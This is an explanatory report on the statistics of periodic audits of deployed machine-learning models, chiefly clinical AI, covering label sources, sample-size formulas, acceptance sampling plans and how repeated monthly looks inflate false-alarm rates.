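# Periodic audits of deployed machine-learning models and the statistical cost of repeated looks

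## What a periodic audit of a deployed model measures

A periodic audit of a machine-learning model is a repeated check of the answers it gives in everyday use. An auditor draws a random set of the model's outputs, the *audit sample*, and a reviewer compares each one with a reference answer, usually called a *label*. The share of the sample that is wrong is an estimate of the model's error rate. Much of the guidance on such audits comes from medicine, where hospitals use software to read scans, but the arithmetic is the same for a model that screens loan applications.

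The audit sample is a small part of the model's output, so its error rate will differ by chance from the model's true rate. An organisation therefore needs a rule for how many errors justify action. The simplest rules assume that the organisation counts the errors once, when the whole sample has been reviewed. An organisation that reviews a portion each month will probably look at the results each month too, and every extra look is another chance for a false alarm or false reassurance.

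### Why a tested model needs checking again

Developers test a model before release on data they already hold, but the data it receives change after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual causes in medicine, including different patients, new clinical practice and replaced equipment. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists (March 2026), describes a breast screening site where a routine software upgrade to the mammography system altered the contrast and processing of the images. The AI tool that read them then flagged nearly half of all studies for recall, three times as many as before, until a new threshold brought the rate back to normal.

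People can notice a large change in a model's error rate without a statistical test. But a rise from 5% to 7% adds only two mistakes per hundred outputs, and a clinician who sees a few cases a day is unlikely to notice it.

Periodic audits check whether a model has drifted, meaning that its inputs or performance have changed over time. How often models get worse is less certain than the warnings suggest. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation, excluding any system whose parameters or thresholds changed during the study. None of the four held its pre-release performance steadily in use, but four systems at one site are too few to give a general rate. The much-quoted figure of 91% doesn't give one either. It comes from a study of 128 pairings of models and datasets across several fields, and *High Time for Pathology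 AI* warns against reading it as the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate.

Users can get worse answers even when the model has not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces user complaints in spring 2026 to three separate changes affecting the company's coding assistant and two related products. The API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected. After an earlier episode, which Willison (2025) discusses, the company conceded that its own evaluations had not captured the decline users noticed. That is a reason to audit live outputs rather than only rerun the old test.

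### Where the labels come from

An auditor needs reference labels to count a model's errors. For medical images, the Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome, and accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging where those are missing. The preferred labels tend to come late, because a biopsy takes time and an outcome may take months. An expert's reading is quicker, but the expert has to be paid. As *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* notes, a small labelled sample gives a wide confidence interval, which means the data leave a wide range of error rates plausible.

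Automation can remove labels that routine work used to produce. If software clears "normal" chest X-rays without a radiologist, there is no human report to compare with the software's result. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared images as a continuing audit. The hospital would then be paying for readings done specifically to produce labels.

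A model's warnings can also distort the labels used to audit it. If the model warns of an infection, the doctor treats the patient at once and the infection never develops, the record shows a warning with no illness after it, which looks like an error. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) raises this problem and a possible remedy, which is to withhold the model's advice for some patients and see what happens to them. Ethics or regulation may rule that out.

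The same review covers a cheaper source of labels, in which a language model extracts diagnoses from written radiology reports, and cautions that these labels also contain mistakes. If a model that answers yes or no is wrong 5% of the time, and the labels are wrong 2% of the time, independently of the model, the two will disagree on about 6.8% of outputs. An audit designed to detect an error rate of 7% would then probably fail a model that is within its 5% limit.

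### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

People often use the terms for checking a model interchangeably, but the Royal College of Radiologists distinguishes three. *Evaluation* takes place before or at deployment and confirms that the model performs as expected. *Auditing* and *monitoring* take place after release. Auditing is a structured, periodic review of outputs against a reference standard, so it requires labels. Monitoring is the continuous or routine observation of operational performance and safety indicators, such as how often the tool flags an abnormality. It does not require labels, and it can pick up signs of change between audits.

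The outputs included in an audit determine what it measures. In the simplest protocol that the College offers for a tool that detects a collapsed lung, staff review every X-ray the tool flagged. This measures the share of flags that were correct, but not how many collapsed lungs the tool missed, because staff don't review the X-rays it didn't flag. A more thorough version compares the tool's findings with the radiologists' reports and sends disagreements to an expert, but a case that both the tool and the radiologist got wrong still counts as correct. Reviewing a random sample of all outputs, with an independent label for each, avoids both problems but takes more work.

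The College leaves audit frequency, sample size and escalation thresholds to local governance meetings, which should set them in proportion to clinical risk and workload. This discretion is sensible because a department with one scanner and a national screening programme have different needs, but the people making these statistical decisions may have no statistician to help them. The College gives the example of a rate of disagreement between tool and radiologist that rises from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles, which could prompt a targeted review. With 100 cases in each cycle, that increase from three disagreements to eight could easily occur by chance, whereas chance would be an implausible explanation for the same change in rate with 1,000 cases in each.

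There is no standard method for monitoring a deployed model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-4, draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring after deployment as "nascent". Practitioners said they lacked trusted guidelines, good reference data, performance baselines and thresholds for action. One participant said that people in effect ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Others asked how often to monitor, how monitoring differs from an audit, and how statistics need to change once a model moves from development into continuous use. The report leaves these questions open. Its evidence comes from practitioners' accounts and published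 papers, with an emphasis on generative AI, so it shows where people find methods lacking but not how much harm this has caused.

### The case for a formal test

Dolin and colleagues argue that existing checks on clinical AI are manual, sporadic and reactive, and that the harm may already be done by the time a clinician notices a decline. They want hospitals to treat the question "has this model got worse?" as a statistical hypothesis test, with a stated chance of a false alarm and of a missed decline. They report that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

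The 9% figure comes from Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), who read the public summaries of 692 devices for *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* and found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in 62 of them. They counted what manufacturers' documents contained, and a hospital may audit a tool even if those documents never mention it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals did some monitoring after implementation in 2024, though most of those had no continuous detection of drift. Monitoring is therefore much more common than the 9% suggests, but its quality is harder to judge. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), whose team at the Mayo Clinic has put 17 algorithms into radiology practice, report in *State of the AI* that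 they found few published accounts of practical experience.

Dolin and colleagues compare their proposal with other approaches. A model that keeps learning from new data could adapt to change, but it needs a steady supply of labels and leaves regulators with no fixed version to inspect. Bayesian change-point detection, which updates the probability that a shift has occurred as data arrive, depends on prior estimates that hospitals seldom have. A hypothesis test requires less and has explicit error rates, but those rates are reliable only if the test's assumptions hold. Dolin and colleagues assume that cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution. They also consider only predictive models, not generative ones such as chatbots.

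Their framework includes two tests of performance. One compares the model's performance with its performance before release. The other, which they call specification threshold testing, compares it with a fixed minimum standard. An audit with a tolerated error rate is a test of this second kind.

### The test in small numbers

Suppose an organisation tolerates an error rate of 5% and checks 100 outputs. A model with a true error rate of 5% will average five errors per sample, but it will make exactly five in fewer than one sample in five. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2 errors. Dividing by the 100 outputs gives the *standard error* of the proportion, about 2.2 percentage points. In general, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true error rate and n is the number of outputs checked.

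The *null hypothesis* is what the auditor assumes until the data contradict it, here that the error rate is at most 5%. If the auditor raises the alarm at ten or more errors, a model with an error rate of exactly 5% will trigger it by chance about 2.8% of the time. This false alarm is a *type I error*, the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and its probability is called *alpha*. *Power* is the probability that the audit detects a failure of a given size. If the true rate has risen to 7%, the count reaches ten only about 16% of the time, so this audit would usually miss the failure.

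Lowering the limit to eight errors would raise power to 40% and the false-alarm rate to 13%. The auditor would miss fewer real declines but raise more false alarms, and needs more labels to reduce both mistakes.

To compare samples of different sizes, statisticians convert the result into a *z statistic*, the distance between the observed rate and the tolerated rate, counted in standard errors:

z = (observed rate − tolerated rate) / √(tolerated rate × (1 − tolerated rate) / n)

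NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a page of the institute's statistics handbook, gives an example from chip-making. Of 200 silicon wafers made with a new process, 26 had defects, a rate of 13% against a historical limit of 10%. The standard error is 2.1 points, so z is 1.41. This is below 1.645, the critical value for a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis. The handbook adds that the new process may still be worse, but that showing this would take more evidence. Likewise, a model that passes its audit may still be worse than before.

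### A year of audits

The rest of this report uses one invented example. An organisation draws 100 outputs a month from a deployed model, 1,200 in a year, and obtains a label for each. It tolerates an error rate of 5% and wants to find out if the rate has reached 7%. It uses a one-sided test, because it doesn't need an alarm when the model improves, and sets alpha at 2.5%. Alpha is unrelated to the tolerated error rate. It is the probability that the audit raises a false alarm when the model's true error rate is exactly 5%.

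At a true error rate of 5%, the auditor would expect 60 errors in the year, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. An alpha of 2.5% corresponds to a z of 1.96, which puts the limit 14.8 errors above the average. The alarm therefore goes off at 75 errors, an observed rate of 6.25%. This limit is based on a normal approximation. An exact calculation gives a 3.1% chance of 75 or more errors and a 2.3% chance of 76 or more, so an auditor who must stay below 2.5% would set the alarm at 76.

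If the true rate is 7%, the expected count is 84 and the standard deviation is about 8.8. The limit of 75 is roughly one standard deviation below the expected count, so the power is about 85%. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula that produces the same figure. The audit would therefore miss a 7% error rate in roughly one year in seven. It would raise the alarm in somewhat more than a third of years at a true rate of 6%, and almost always at 8%.

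All these figures assume a single analysis in December, after all the labels have arrived. But labels arrive throughout the year, and an organisation that had found 50 errors by the end of May would find it hard to justify ignoring them until December. Any analysis of the data so far that could lead to a decision is a *look*, and the plan above allows for one. What changes if someone looks every month?

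## Setting the total sample and dividing it into months

That depends on how the organisation uses each month's 100 labels. It can combine them into one yearly sample and judge the model once, in December, or it can run twelve small audits and pass or fail the model after each one. The reviewers do the same work either way, but the pooled sample is far more likely to reveal a 7% error rate. A cancer registry in British Columbia, a Mayo Clinic laboratory and Moscow's radiology service have all published how they chose their samples.

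### How many labels the test needs

When an audit compares one error rate with a fixed limit, the sample size follows from the tolerated rate p₀, the rate to detect p₁, alpha, and β, the chance of missing the failure (so that power is 1 − β):

n = [(z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here z₁₋α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. In the running example it is 1.96, and for 85% power z₁₋β is 1.04. The two terms in the numerator are 0.427 and 0.264. Dividing their sum by the gap of 0.02 gives 34.6, and squaring the result gives about 1,196 labels, which the organisation rounds up to 1,200.

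The gap between the two rates has the largest effect on the sample size, because the formula squares it. Detecting a rise to 6% instead of 7% would take about 4,500 labels, while a rise to 8% would take 560. Raising the power from 85% to 90% adds only about 220 labels.

Reviewers' capacity for detailed review sometimes determines the sample size, as it did in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*. Two neurologists reviewed 100 conversations that an earlier check had classed as adequate, to see whether the check had missed safety problems. This is a reasonable way to start, provided everyone understands that 100 cases can't rule out a low rate of problems. Even if reviewers found none, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

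### When experts and model read the same cases

At the British Columbia Cancer Registry, older rule-based software picks out the pathology reports that seem to describe a tumour the registry must record, about 127,000 a year. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that some 30–35% of these do not qualify. Staff used to remove those by hand, and language models now do it.

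To audit the models, Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, borrowed the design of an equivalence trial, which tests whether two treatments differ by less than a set margin. Experts and models classify the same random sample of reports, and the experts don't know whether any software has classified a report before. The registry accepts a difference in accuracy of up to two percentage points. The formula for the sample is:

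N = 2 × ((z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) / δ)² × p(1 − p)

The margin δ is 0.02, and the experts' expected accuracy p is 98%. With alpha at 5%, split between the two directions of error, the first z is 1.96. The registry wanted 97.5% power, so the second z is also 1.96. Their sum divided by 0.02 is 196, and 196² is 38,416. Multiplying by 0.98 × 0.02 gives 753, and doubling that gives 1,506 reports. The registry allowed its experts one minute per report, so the sample takes about 25 hours to read.

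The formula comes from a guide to clinical trials, Zhong's *How to Calculate Sample Size in Randomized Controlled Trial?* (2009), where N is the number of patients in each of two separate groups. It includes a factor of 2 because each group adds its own chance variation. But the registry has only one group of reports, which experts and models both read, so the formula may not fit.

When two readers classify the same cases, only the *discordant* cases, which one reader gets right and the other gets wrong, provide evidence of a difference between them. If the two readers are equally accurate, the required sample is ((z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) / δ)² multiplied by the discordant share. If the experts and the model are each right 98% of the time and err independently, the discordant share is 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or 3.92%, and the required sample is again 1,506 cases. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative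 diagnostic accuracy study* gives a range for the discordant share, from the difference between the two accuracies up to the value under independence.

Experts and models probably do not err independently, because an ambiguous report is hard for both. If half of each reader's mistakes fell on the same reports, the discordant share would be 2% and 768 reports would be enough. If their mistakes never coincided, the registry would need 1,537. The borrowed formula is therefore close to the worst case. It gives a safe sample size, but the experts may have had to read twice as many reports as necessary.

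The overlap is hard to know in advance. In *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies*, McCray, Titman and colleagues (2017) planned a comparison of two ways of diagnosing pancreatic cancer. To compare how many cancers each one caught, they needed from 186 to 598 patients, depending on how often the two results agreed. They recommend estimating the overlap partway through and then adjusting the total. Another option is to assume a range at the start for the share of cases where the two methods disagree. The trial in *Is a Single Nephrographic Phase Computed Tomography Sufficient for Detecting Urothelial Carcinoma* assumed 5% to 10%, which gave a minimum of 200 to 229 patients. An auditor who samples monthly could estimate the overlap from the first few months.

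The registry's figure of 97.5% power is slightly too high for a different reason. An equivalence test succeeds only if it shows both that the model is not much worse than the experts and that it is not much better, as *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* sets out. With 1,506 reports and independent errors, the test succeeds 95% of the time if the model exactly matches the experts, but only about 42% of the time if the model is one point less accurate, even though one point is within the margin. The registry's 98% target also applies only to reports of tumours that it must record. The sample would contain about 1,000 of those, and for them alone the power is about 78%.

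Deciding what counts as a correct answer is a harder problem. The audit treats the experts' decisions as correct by definition, so the only rate to estimate is the share of reports on which the model disagrees with them. The one-sample formula for the running example is then the natural choice, and a model that agrees with the experts 98% of the time is exactly at the two-point margin and would almost never pass. To compare two accuracies, the registry would need a third source of correct answers, such as a panel that settles disagreements, and the paper does not describe one.

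None of this affected the first audit, because the model failed by a wide margin. It had correctly classified 98% of reportable and 90% of non-reportable tumours in testing, but only 85% and 70% on live reports. The team traced the failure partly to the training data, which over-represented some rare kinds of non-reportable tumour because they had tried to cover every kind, and partly to an over-complicated model with thresholds tuned to that data. They retrained with a simpler design on a random sample of 40,000 reports, and the new models passed a repeat audit.

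The registry then divided the total sample into twelve equal parts, so that its experts review about 125 reports a month, roughly two hours' work. Gondara, Simkin and Devji explain that each month's results can reveal a problem early, and that by the end of the year the registry has the full sample for a proper analysis. But they give no rule for how bad a month's results must be before anyone acts.

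### Acceptance sampling

The Mayo Clinic and Moscow plans come from factory inspection. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch of goods and accepts the batch if the number of defects is no higher than a fixed *acceptance number*. The plan consists of two numbers, the sample size and the acceptance number, and staff can apply it without further calculation.

At the Mayo Clinic, a neural network helps technologists look for leukaemia cells that remain after treatment. Technologists look closely at the cells it flags, so they can easily correct a false alarm, but a missed cancer is harder to spot among millions of normal cells. Seheult, Otteson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach*, therefore audit negative results, meaning cases the technologist judged free of disease after reviewing the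 network's output. The laboratory reports about 74 of these a month, or 444 in six months. Senior staff re-examine 84 of the 444, 14 each month, and the laboratory analyses the results at the end of the six months. More than one false negative triggers an investigation.

The laboratory wanted 95% confidence that at least 95% of its negative results were correct. Since 5% of 444 is 22.2, the smallest number of wrong results that breaks this standard is 23. The plan must therefore pass a half-year with 23 wrong results less than 5% of the time. Because the sample is a sizeable part of the batch, and no case can come up twice, the right tool is the *hypergeometric distribution*. If D of N results are wrong, the probability that a sample of n contains exactly k of them is:

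P(k) = C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 444, D = 23 and n = 84, the probability of finding no wrong results is 0.7%, and of finding exactly one is 4.0%. The plan would therefore pass such a half-year 4.7% of the time, just under the limit. A sample of 83 would also have been enough, but 84 divides evenly into six months. A laboratory with a very large number of negative results would need 93.

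This plan puts the burden of proof on the laboratory, so it leads to a fair number of investigations when little is wrong. If four of the 444 results are wrong (0.9%), the sample will contain at least two of them, and so trigger an investigation, in about 16% of cycles. With five wrong results (1.1%), nearly one cycle in four leads to an investigation. At 2%, still far below the 5% limit, more than half do. A larger sample with a higher acceptance number would distinguish good half-years from bad ones more reliably, but staff would have to re-examine more cases.

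In the first cycle, from May to November 2024, the reviewers found one false negative in the 84 cases, the most the laboratory could have and still pass. The missed case had an unusual cell type that lacked a marker this leukaemia normally carries. If the reviewers had found a second false negative in, say, the third month, the laboratory would have had no statistical reason to wait for the other three months, since no later finding could have changed the result to a pass. Stopping early in this way does not raise the false-alarm rate, because the laboratory still applies the rule for the full sample.

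Moscow's plan gives a verdict on each batch, which is the set of scans an AI system has processed in one reporting period. Chetverikov, Arzamasov and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches to Sampling for Quality Control of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research*, wanted to limit two risks. The *supplier's risk* is the chance of rejecting a good batch, which they defined as one with 1% defective results, and they capped it at 5%. The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a bad batch, with 10% defective, and they capped that at 10%. With an acceptance number of two, they calculated the risks for four sample sizes:

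| Studies in the sample | Chance of accepting a batch with 10% defects | Chance of rejecting a batch with 1% defects |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 41% | 0% |
| 50 | 11% | 1% |
| 80 | 1% | 5% |
| 138 | 0% | 16% |

Of the sizes compared, only 80 satisfies both limits, although a recalculation shows that any size from 52 to 82 would. The largest sample is worse for the supplier because the expected number of defects grows while the acceptance number stays at two. The figure of 138 came from a different formula, n = z²p(1 − p)/Δ², which sizes a sample so that the estimate falls within a margin Δ, here five points, of the true rate. Chetverikov and colleagues point out that this formula does not account for the chance of missing a failure.

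They also looked up plans in the inspection standard ISO 2859-1, which gave samples of 125 or 500. They describe these as plans for a quality level of 10%, but the supplier's risks they quote, 11.8% and 9.02%, match a defect rate of 0.1%, so the plans are a hundred times stricter than described. Ready-made tables save calculation, but an auditor should still check what error rate a plan would accept.

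A plan is useful only for the error rates it was designed for. If the organisation in the running example adopted Moscow's sample of 80 studies and acceptance number of two, it would reject a model with a 5% error rate about 77% of the time, even though 5% is within the organisation's limit.

### Drawing each month's cases

Each month's sample has to be random, or the yearly total will not represent the year. The simplest method is to list all the month's outputs and have a computer choose 100 at random. The Parkinson's chatbot team fixed the seed of the random number generator so anyone could reproduce the selection. Another method is to take cases at equal intervals. *AI to review government records* describes a test that took every 11,800th file from 11.8 million, for a sample of 1,000. This works well if the list has no repeating pattern that matches the interval. Taking the first 100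 outputs of the month would be worse than either method, because they come from a few days and perhaps a single shift of staff.

Auditors often want to review suspicious cases too, and they can if they label those cases and keep them separate from the random sample. The hospital in *Real-Time Medical Record Quality Control System (MRQCS)* gave its reviewers a mixture of records that its software had scored badly and records drawn at random, without marking in the data which were which. As a result, nobody can calculate an unbiased defect rate from those reviews, and a comparison with the period before the software may be biased.

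The number of outputs usually varies from month to month. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert in Moscow reviewed 20 random studies a month from March to December 2021, then 80 a month in 2022, when the testing team had more resources. Meanwhile, the flow of studies grew from about 18,000 a month to 35,000. A study from 2022 was therefore about twice as likely to be sampled as one from 2021. The 2021 studies made up 30% of all studies but only 17% of the sample, so a simple average of all 1,160 reviews would mostly reflect 2022.

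The same thing can hide a failure in the running example. Suppose the model produces 2,000 outputs in each of six quiet months and 6,000 in each of six busy ones, and is wrong 4% of the time in the quiet months and 8% in the busy ones. Its error rate over the year is 7%. But if the auditor labels 100 outputs from every month, the expected number of errors is 72, an apparent rate of 6%, and the auditor would probably find fewer than the limit of 75.

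The auditor can correct this in two ways. The first is to weight each month's error rate by that month's share of the year's outputs. This gives the right answer on average but loses some precision. With these volumes, 1,200 weighted labels are about as informative as 960 drawn in proportion to monthly volume. The second is to label a fixed fraction of each month's outputs. One in forty gives 50 labels in a quiet month and 150 in a busy one. The total is still 1,200 and the auditor doesn't need weights, but the reviewers' workload triples in busy months. If the volumes differ only slightly, equal monthly samples are fine.

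A random sample may also contain very few of the cases that matter most. Moscow's 1,160 mammograms included only four in the category most suggestive of cancer and none from 16 of the city's 112 participating facilities. A *stratified* sample avoids this by dividing the outputs into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number at random from each. The overall error rate needs to be weighted only if the auditor samples the groups out of proportion to their size, for example by taking extra cases from a small one.

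Suppose a tenth of the outputs in the running example concern high-risk patients. A simple random sample would include about 120 of them in a year. Taking 30 of each month's 100 labels from this group would raise that to 360 and cut the standard error of the group's error rate from about 2.0 points to 1.1, but the estimate for the whole model would be only as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 1,000 labels. Not stratifying is a good default, and the chatbot team chose it because they wanted one overall rate and had no earlier evidence that any group was at higher risk.

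Consistent labels matter as much as consistent sampling. Moscow used one radiologist at a time, and a new one took over in the fifteenth month. The model's clinical score fell in that month and the next. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the fall to the change of reviewer, but the developer also installed a new version of the model in the fifteenth month, so the scores alone are not enough to identify the cause. Having both radiologists score the same month's cases would have revealed any difference between them.

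### One yearly verdict or twelve monthly ones

After settling the sampling, the organisation still has to decide whether to judge the model monthly or yearly. The table compares the two choices for the running example. The monthly audit raises the alarm at ten errors in 100, and the yearly audit at 75 in 1,200.

| True error rate | Chance of an alarm in a single month | Chance of an alarm from the pooled year |
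|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 6% | 8% | 37% |
| 7% | 16% | about 85% |
| 8% | 28% | 99% |
| 10% | 55% | over 99% |

A single month's sample detects a 7% error rate only about one time in six, because its standard error is 2.2 points, which is larger than the two-point rise the auditor is looking for. The standard error for the pooled 1,200 outputs is 0.63 points. If the true rate is 7%, three or four months of the year will probably show five errors or fewer and look acceptable. About three months will probably show seven errors or more even if the true rate is 5%.

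To give each monthly verdict the same power as the yearly one, the organisation would need 1,200 labels a month, or 14,400 a year. Moscow's plan needs only 80 studies because it is designed to distinguish a defect rate of 1% from one of 10%, a much wider gap. Even for that, 20 studies a month were too few, because with an acceptance number of two, a batch with 10% defects would pass about two times in three. In any case, Moscow's monthly expert reviews had no pass mark. The expert's scores went to the developer as advice, and the formal 10% limit on technical defects applied to all of the month's studies.

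Each month's share of the registry's sample is also too small for the registry's own test. With 125 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between experts and model extends about 3.5 points either way, so it would not normally fit within the two-point margin. In *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs*, Gondara, Arbour and colleagues (2025) now suggest auditing deployed models at regular intervals, such as every six months. Half of the registry's yearly sample would give about 58% power to show that a model matches the experts, so testing every six months to the original standard would need the full 1,506 reports each time.

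Monthly results can still reveal large failures. When the registry's first model fell from 98% to 85% accuracy on reportable tumours, a month's portion would have contained about 13 errors on such reports instead of fewer than two, enough to act on without waiting until December. In the running example, one month's portion would detect an error rate of 15% about 94% of the time.

An organisation could collect 100 labels a month and raise an alarm in any month with ten or more errors. If the true error rate were 7% all year, this rule would raise at least one alarm in about 88% of years, slightly more often than the yearly test. But if the model were within its limit, there would be twelve chances of a false alarm each year instead of one.

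## Why repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate

How much those extra chances matter depends on whether each verdict uses new data. If each of twelve audits uses 100 fresh outputs, the audits are independent and the chance of at least one false alarm rises quickly. The chance rises more slowly when the audits look at a single growing sample, because their data overlap, and some looks don't raise it at all.

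### A new sample and a new verdict every month

A test that raises a false alarm with probability α avoids one with probability 1 − α. If K tests are independent, the chance that all of them avoid a false alarm is (1 − α)^K, so the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − α)^K

In the running example, the monthly limit of ten errors has a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, so the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve months is 1 − 0.972¹², or 29%. An organisation that used this rule on a large set of models, all exactly at the tolerated error rate, would investigate more than a quarter of them every year because of chance alone.

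Moscow's plan of 80 studies has the same problem. The supplier's risk is 4.7%, which Chetverikov and colleagues round to 5%, and that is reasonable for one batch. But a service with 1% defects that is tested every month will fail at least once in 44% of years. Twelve tests of this size are realistic. *Technological defects in software based on artificial intelligence* (Zinchenko, Arzamasov and colleagues, 2023) reports twelve samples of 80 brain scans each, collected in 2022–2023. Moscow's technical checks can also be weekly (Zinchenko, Arzamasov and colleagues, 2022, *Methodology for Conducting Post-Marketing Surveillance of Software as a Medical Device*). Under a weekly 80-study test, the same service would fail at least once in 92% of years.

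One remedy is a stricter monthly limit. To keep the yearly false-alarm rate at 2.5%, each of the twelve tests must have a rate of only 0.21%, which in the running example means waiting for 13 errors in a month instead of 10. A model with a 7% error rate seldom makes that many. Another remedy is to act only after two bad months. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) shows that requiring r significant results before acting divides the worst-case false-alarm rate by r, however the tests are related. With twelve tests at 2.8% and r = 2, the worst case is 17%. If the months are independent, the rate is much lower.

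| Rule for raising the alarm | Chance of an alarm in a year, true rate 5% | Chance of an alarm in a year, true rate 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten errors in any month | 29% | 88% |
| Thirteen errors in any month | 1.7% | 24% |
| Ten errors in each of two months | 4.4% | 60% |
| 75 errors in the pooled year | 3.1% | about 85% |

Waiting for a second bad month is clearly better than raising the limit to 13, but the pooled sample is better than both. The monthly rules discard information, because a month with nine errors counts the same as a month with none.

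Retests can also let a bad model through. The yearly audit misses a 7% error rate about 15% of the time. If a supplier can ask for a second audit of a failed model without changing it, and one pass is enough, the chance that the model gets through rises to about 28%.

### Several looks at one growing sample

An auditor who pools the labels can still look every month, by comparing all the errors so far with a limit for that number of outputs. Each look then reuses the data from the previous ones. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, write the test statistic at look k as:

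Z(k) = (Z\*(1) + … + Z\*(k)) / √k

Here Z\*(1) is the z statistic for the first month's data alone, Z\*(2) is for the second month's, and so on. When the true error rate is 5%, each has a variance of 1, so the sum of the first k has a variance of k, and dividing by √k brings the variance back to 1. Two looks at the same sample share the earlier months' data, so their statistics are correlated. If the first look comes after n₁ outputs and the second after n₂, the correlation is √(n₁/n₂).

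Suppose the organisation looks twice, in June after 600 outputs and in December after 1,200, and uses a z of 1.96 both times. The limits are 41 errors in June and 75 in December, and the correlation between the two error counts is √(600/1,200), or 0.71. Under the normal approximation, a model with a true error rate of 5% has a 2.5% chance of crossing each limit and a 0.85% chance of crossing both. Adding the two 2.5% chances counts the years with both crossings twice, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 2.5% + 2.5% − 0.85%, or about 4.2%.

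Only about a third of the years with a false alarm in June would still be over the limit in December. In the other two-thirds, results from the second half of the year would bring the total back within the limit. A single look in December would not raise an alarm in those years, so they account for the whole increase in the false-alarm rate from 2.5% to 4.2%.

The false-alarm rate also depends on when the extra look happens. If the first look is in January instead of June, the two samples have little in common and the rate is about 4.8%. If it is in November, the samples are nearly the same and the rate is about 3.2%.

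Longer series have no such simple formula, so a computer has to work through the looks in order, carrying forward at each one only the cases that have not yet crossed a limit. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published calculations of this kind in 1969. The middle column below gives the figures from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) for a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each look. The last column applies the formula for independent tests.

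| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of a false alarm, one growing sample | Chance of a false alarm, separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 14% |
| 4 | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | over 99% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

When each look includes all the data collected so far, later looks add less to the false-alarm rate than early ones because they share more of their data with the looks before them. If the looks are equally spaced, the correlation between the first and second is 0.71, while the correlation between the eleventh and twelfth is 0.96. Doubling the number of looks from 10 to 20 adds six percentage points to the false-alarm rate, as do the last two or three looks in a series of about five.

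Pocock's figures assume equally spaced looks at normally distributed data, although he notes that other kinds of data give broadly similar results. Twelve looks would give a false-alarm rate of about 21%. The running example uses a one-sided test with an alpha of 2.5%, so its rate is about half that, roughly 10%. The exact rate is slightly higher because the limits are whole numbers of errors and the normal approximation is slightly optimistic. Twelve separate tests at 2.5%, each on one month's data, would give 26%. Pooling the data therefore avoids much of the increase, but an organisation that looks every month without a correction still has about four times the false-alarm rate it planned for.

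Pocock describes a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five looks at the data at roughly equal intervals. The difference in response rates was not significant at any of the first four looks and had almost vanished at the third. At the fifth, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good) was below 0.05, which would have counted as significant if it had been the only look. But five looks give a 14% chance of at least one such result when the treatments are equally good, so Pocock called the difference "interesting but inconclusive".

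An auditor can make this allowance only if they know how many looks there were. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with insisting that a trial's protocol state the number and timing of its looks in advance. Unplanned looks are easy to miss. If an auditor finds 72 errors in December, three short of the limit, and orders another 300 labels to be sure, checking the new total is a second look.

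### Why adding the levels gives the wrong answer

Four looks at the 5% level give a false-alarm rate of 13%, as the table shows. People often overestimate this rate by multiplying the number of looks by alpha. Lew, Liang and Doros (2015) do this for a trial with four looks in *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* and get "about 20 % = 4 × 5 %". Even four completely separate samples would give slightly less than 20%, because some series contain two false alarms and the sum counts those series twice.

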